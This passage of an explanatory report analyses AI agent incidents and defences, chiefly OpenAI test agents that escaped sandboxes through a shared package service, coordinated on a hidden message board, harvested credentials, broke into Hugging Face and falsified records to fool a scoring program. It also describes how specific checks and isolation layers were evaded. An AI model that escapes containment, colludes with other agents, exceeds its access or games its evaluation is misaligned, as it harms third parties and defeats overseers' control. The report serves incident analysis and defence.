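The defences ran on different replications, so the table can't rank them precisely. It also overstates how well confirmation would work in an office, because the simulated user judged every request correctly and never tired, unlike the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Confirmation can reduce the share of tasks a model finishes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, though the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without.

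Data-flow tracking interfered less with the work, and GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27 tasks with it. This tracking is better suited to leaks and misdirected payments than to deletions, since a command that wipes a table may not move any data.

Many of the checks on tools compared the text or form of an action with a list and were easy to evade. In one replication, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, and an adapted attack got around it by requesting the balances in an attachment. A check works better if it depends on something that can't change unnoticed. When a tool's maker altered the tool after the user had approved it, approval by name let harm through in 15 of 16 sessions. Approval tied to a fingerprint of the tool's description, checked at every call, let harm through in none of 16.

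Wang and colleagues tested another remedy on the replications that each model had failed most often. After every command result, they added a warning that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. The share of sessions that ended in harm fell from between 85% and 98% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With an unrelated note of the same length, the share was between 83% and 98%. Stating the hazard without its consequence helped less than the full warning, as did repeating the user's rule.

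Warnings are most useful for dangers that a company can't remove quickly, because someone who knows about a hazard can often remove it instead of writing a warning. For example, an engineer who knows that the tests delete live data can usually give the tests another database. Warnings also depend on the model to act on them. In 42 of 208 harmful sessions, the agent still took the harmful step when the researchers reran the session with a warning immediately before that step.

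### From the simulation to a real company

Most replications ran in one simple program that passes text between the model and its tools. When Wang and colleagues ran ten of them in Codex and Claude Code, nine caused no harm in either product, and the tenth caused harm in every session. The tenth recreated an incident in which an agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. An average harm rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of using a particular product for a particular job.

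The builders also had to guess much of what led up to each incident, because public reports seldom include the earlier conversation or the agent's instructions. As a check, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Only six of the 11 pairs matched on whether the incident repeated. In seven other replications, the control differed from the incident in more than the reported cause, so something else may explain part of the measured effect.

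These weaknesses matter less to a company testing its own systems. It has the logs and the real instructions and tools, so it can build a more faithful replication and rerun it whenever it changes models.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The largest AI agent incident of 2026 had many causes. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data as proof.

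OpenAI's technical report traces the path back to training runs in May. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could download ready-made software from a package service that OpenAI ran for them. They found they could also use this service to leave messages for each other.

Two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the company could redact non-public information. Their remit didn't include the training runs in May or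 OpenAI's repairs, so the table relies on OpenAI's own account for the early steps. Nobody has tested the remedies in the last column on the incident itself.

| Step | Layer in place | What happened to it | What would have interrupted the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | A separate sandbox for each run | The runs shared one package service and its credential, and agents could write there | A separate copy of the service and a separate credential for each run |
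| 26 May: agents reach the internet | No direct internet connection in the sandbox | The package service had a connection, and a flaw let agents use it | A service stocked in advance, with no outside connection |
| Late May: an internal team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | Observation by staff | The leaders who handled the July outage weren't aware of the message board | A rule that pauses the run and informs the security team |
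| 26–27 June: agents take administrator control of the package service, and an alert follows | Security monitoring and on-call staff | Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop | A pause by default until someone shows that the activity is harmless |
| 4–7 July: the service fails, and OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | Incident response | Staff removed the shared credential and closed known routes, but the new service was still shared and connected | A test of the isolation before restarting |
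| 8 July: agents get stuck and set up a new message board | Training to stay within the task | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents rarely gave up | A way to report an impossible task and stop |
| 8–10 July: agents get back online and collect exposed credentials | Misuse filters, production instructions and monitors of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI had switched the filters off for the test, and the other protections didn't cover it | Live monitoring with the power to stop a run |
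| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's access controls and monitoring | Agents combined users' exposed credentials with unknown flaws, until Hugging Face detected and removed them | Earlier withdrawal of exposed credentials, and fewer rights for the machines that process uploaded data |
| 13–19 July: agents attack OpenAI's own research systems | General security monitoring | The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July | An alert that suspends the run automatically |

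The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the models and datasets that users share. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had attacked Hugging Face because they wanted the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating. The agents thought the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. An analyst who looked only at what the agents stood to gain would not have predicted this attack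 path.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to find the board.

This pattern suggests that the unsolved tasks pushed agents off course, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Hard tasks also keep an agent working longer, which gives it more time to come across the messages. OpenAI names several other contributors, including a model trained to be highly persistent. Training had also rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings when expected tools were missing or broken. Tasks that seemed impossible also contributed to the UK government's test incident later that month.

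Training may have caused the problem to persist after the July repair. The main model in the attack was in training while agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet through the package service. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during the run. Rebuilding the service erased the notes but not anything the model had learned. A leak in the sandbox during training can therefore weaken two layers of control, the sandbox and the behaviour of the model that later works inside it.

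Outsiders can't yet separate these causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says independent researchers would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data to see what changes. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, readers can't tell whether the agents had instructions to leave outside systems alone.

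### Layers that failed together

Isolation between the runs and isolation from the internet both depended on the package service. Agents could write to it from every sandbox, and it had its own internet connection, so this one badly chosen component defeated both kinds of isolation. They were nominally two layers, but an engineer applying the strict rule for counting layers would have counted them as one.

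The shared credential made this worse in May and June, much as a broad token did at PocketOS, but removing it was not enough. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post on the July message board with only the permissions they needed to install software. Separate credentials would have helped staff trace who had written what, but only a separate service would have kept the runs apart.

Wang and colleagues' replication of this first step supports that conclusion. They gave 70 agents separate work and withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key asked for it there. When the same line listed a read-only store instead, none of the 70 posted anything. In another run, the prompt forbade agents to message each other, but 39 of the 50 without a key still did. That prompt also included a sentence about scoring,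 which may have increased the pressure to finish. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the figures don't estimate how OpenAI's models would respond.

Communication between agents also weakens every other barrier. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents are isolated, only about one gets through on average, but if they share a message board, the first to succeed can tell the rest. The barrier's failure rate for a single agent is then a poor measure of the protection it gives against the group.

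Other layers were also missing because these were internal tests. OpenAI, like AISI, turned off the misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It could still have monitored the tests without affecting the results. OpenAI uses programs to monitor its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these evaluations, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

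The human response also failed more than once. One team saw the message board in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert also learned of it, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. They treated the outage as a security fault in the package service and repaired that fault. OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. Suspicious network activity looks normal in a hacking test, so they may have considered the activity explained once they traced it to ExploitGym.

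OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. This agrees with the engineers' calculations for common cause failures. OpenAI adds that agents would have to get past all the independent controls simultaneously, but that is true only if somebody acts when the first one fails. These agents had two months between the first note and the attack, and could deal with one obstacle at a time.

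### Records and the response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack, which let it use AI agents to reconstruct the sequence in hours instead of days. Investigators at OpenAI then found that credentials the company's agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, which helped connect the two cases.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Misuse filters that can't distinguish investigators from attackers may slow the response to an ongoing attack, so companies should prepare an alternative in advance.

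The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors receive. Both statements could be true if the investigators and the monitors used different copies of the records.

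### OpenAI's estimates of what would have helped

After the incident, OpenAI tested its safeguards on the agents' transcripts and on similar tasks. All of the following figures are its own estimates:

- The monitoring of written reasoning that it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- With the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100.
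- A second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

The first estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The monitors may do worse on the next incident, which could look quite different. A day would have given staff plenty of time to act, but they might still have let the run continue, as they did after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

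The second figure is large, but so was the number of agents. If about 700 would otherwise join an attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves seven, and one agent that finds a way in can share it with others. The estimate also comes from preliminary experiments on individual behaviour, and it may not hold for agents that encourage each other. In one exchange, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when another agent told it to.

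### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off its research sandboxes' access to the package service. It later removed the service from the sandboxes entirely. It also locked away the main model involved. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and a separate set around the larger group of computers. If these controls are separate, an agent that breaks through the first set still has no route out.

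OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the June alert, staff would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. The company is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

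To change the behaviour itself, OpenAI is adding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also training them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. OpenAI announced this training on 26 August and had not published results at that time.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.
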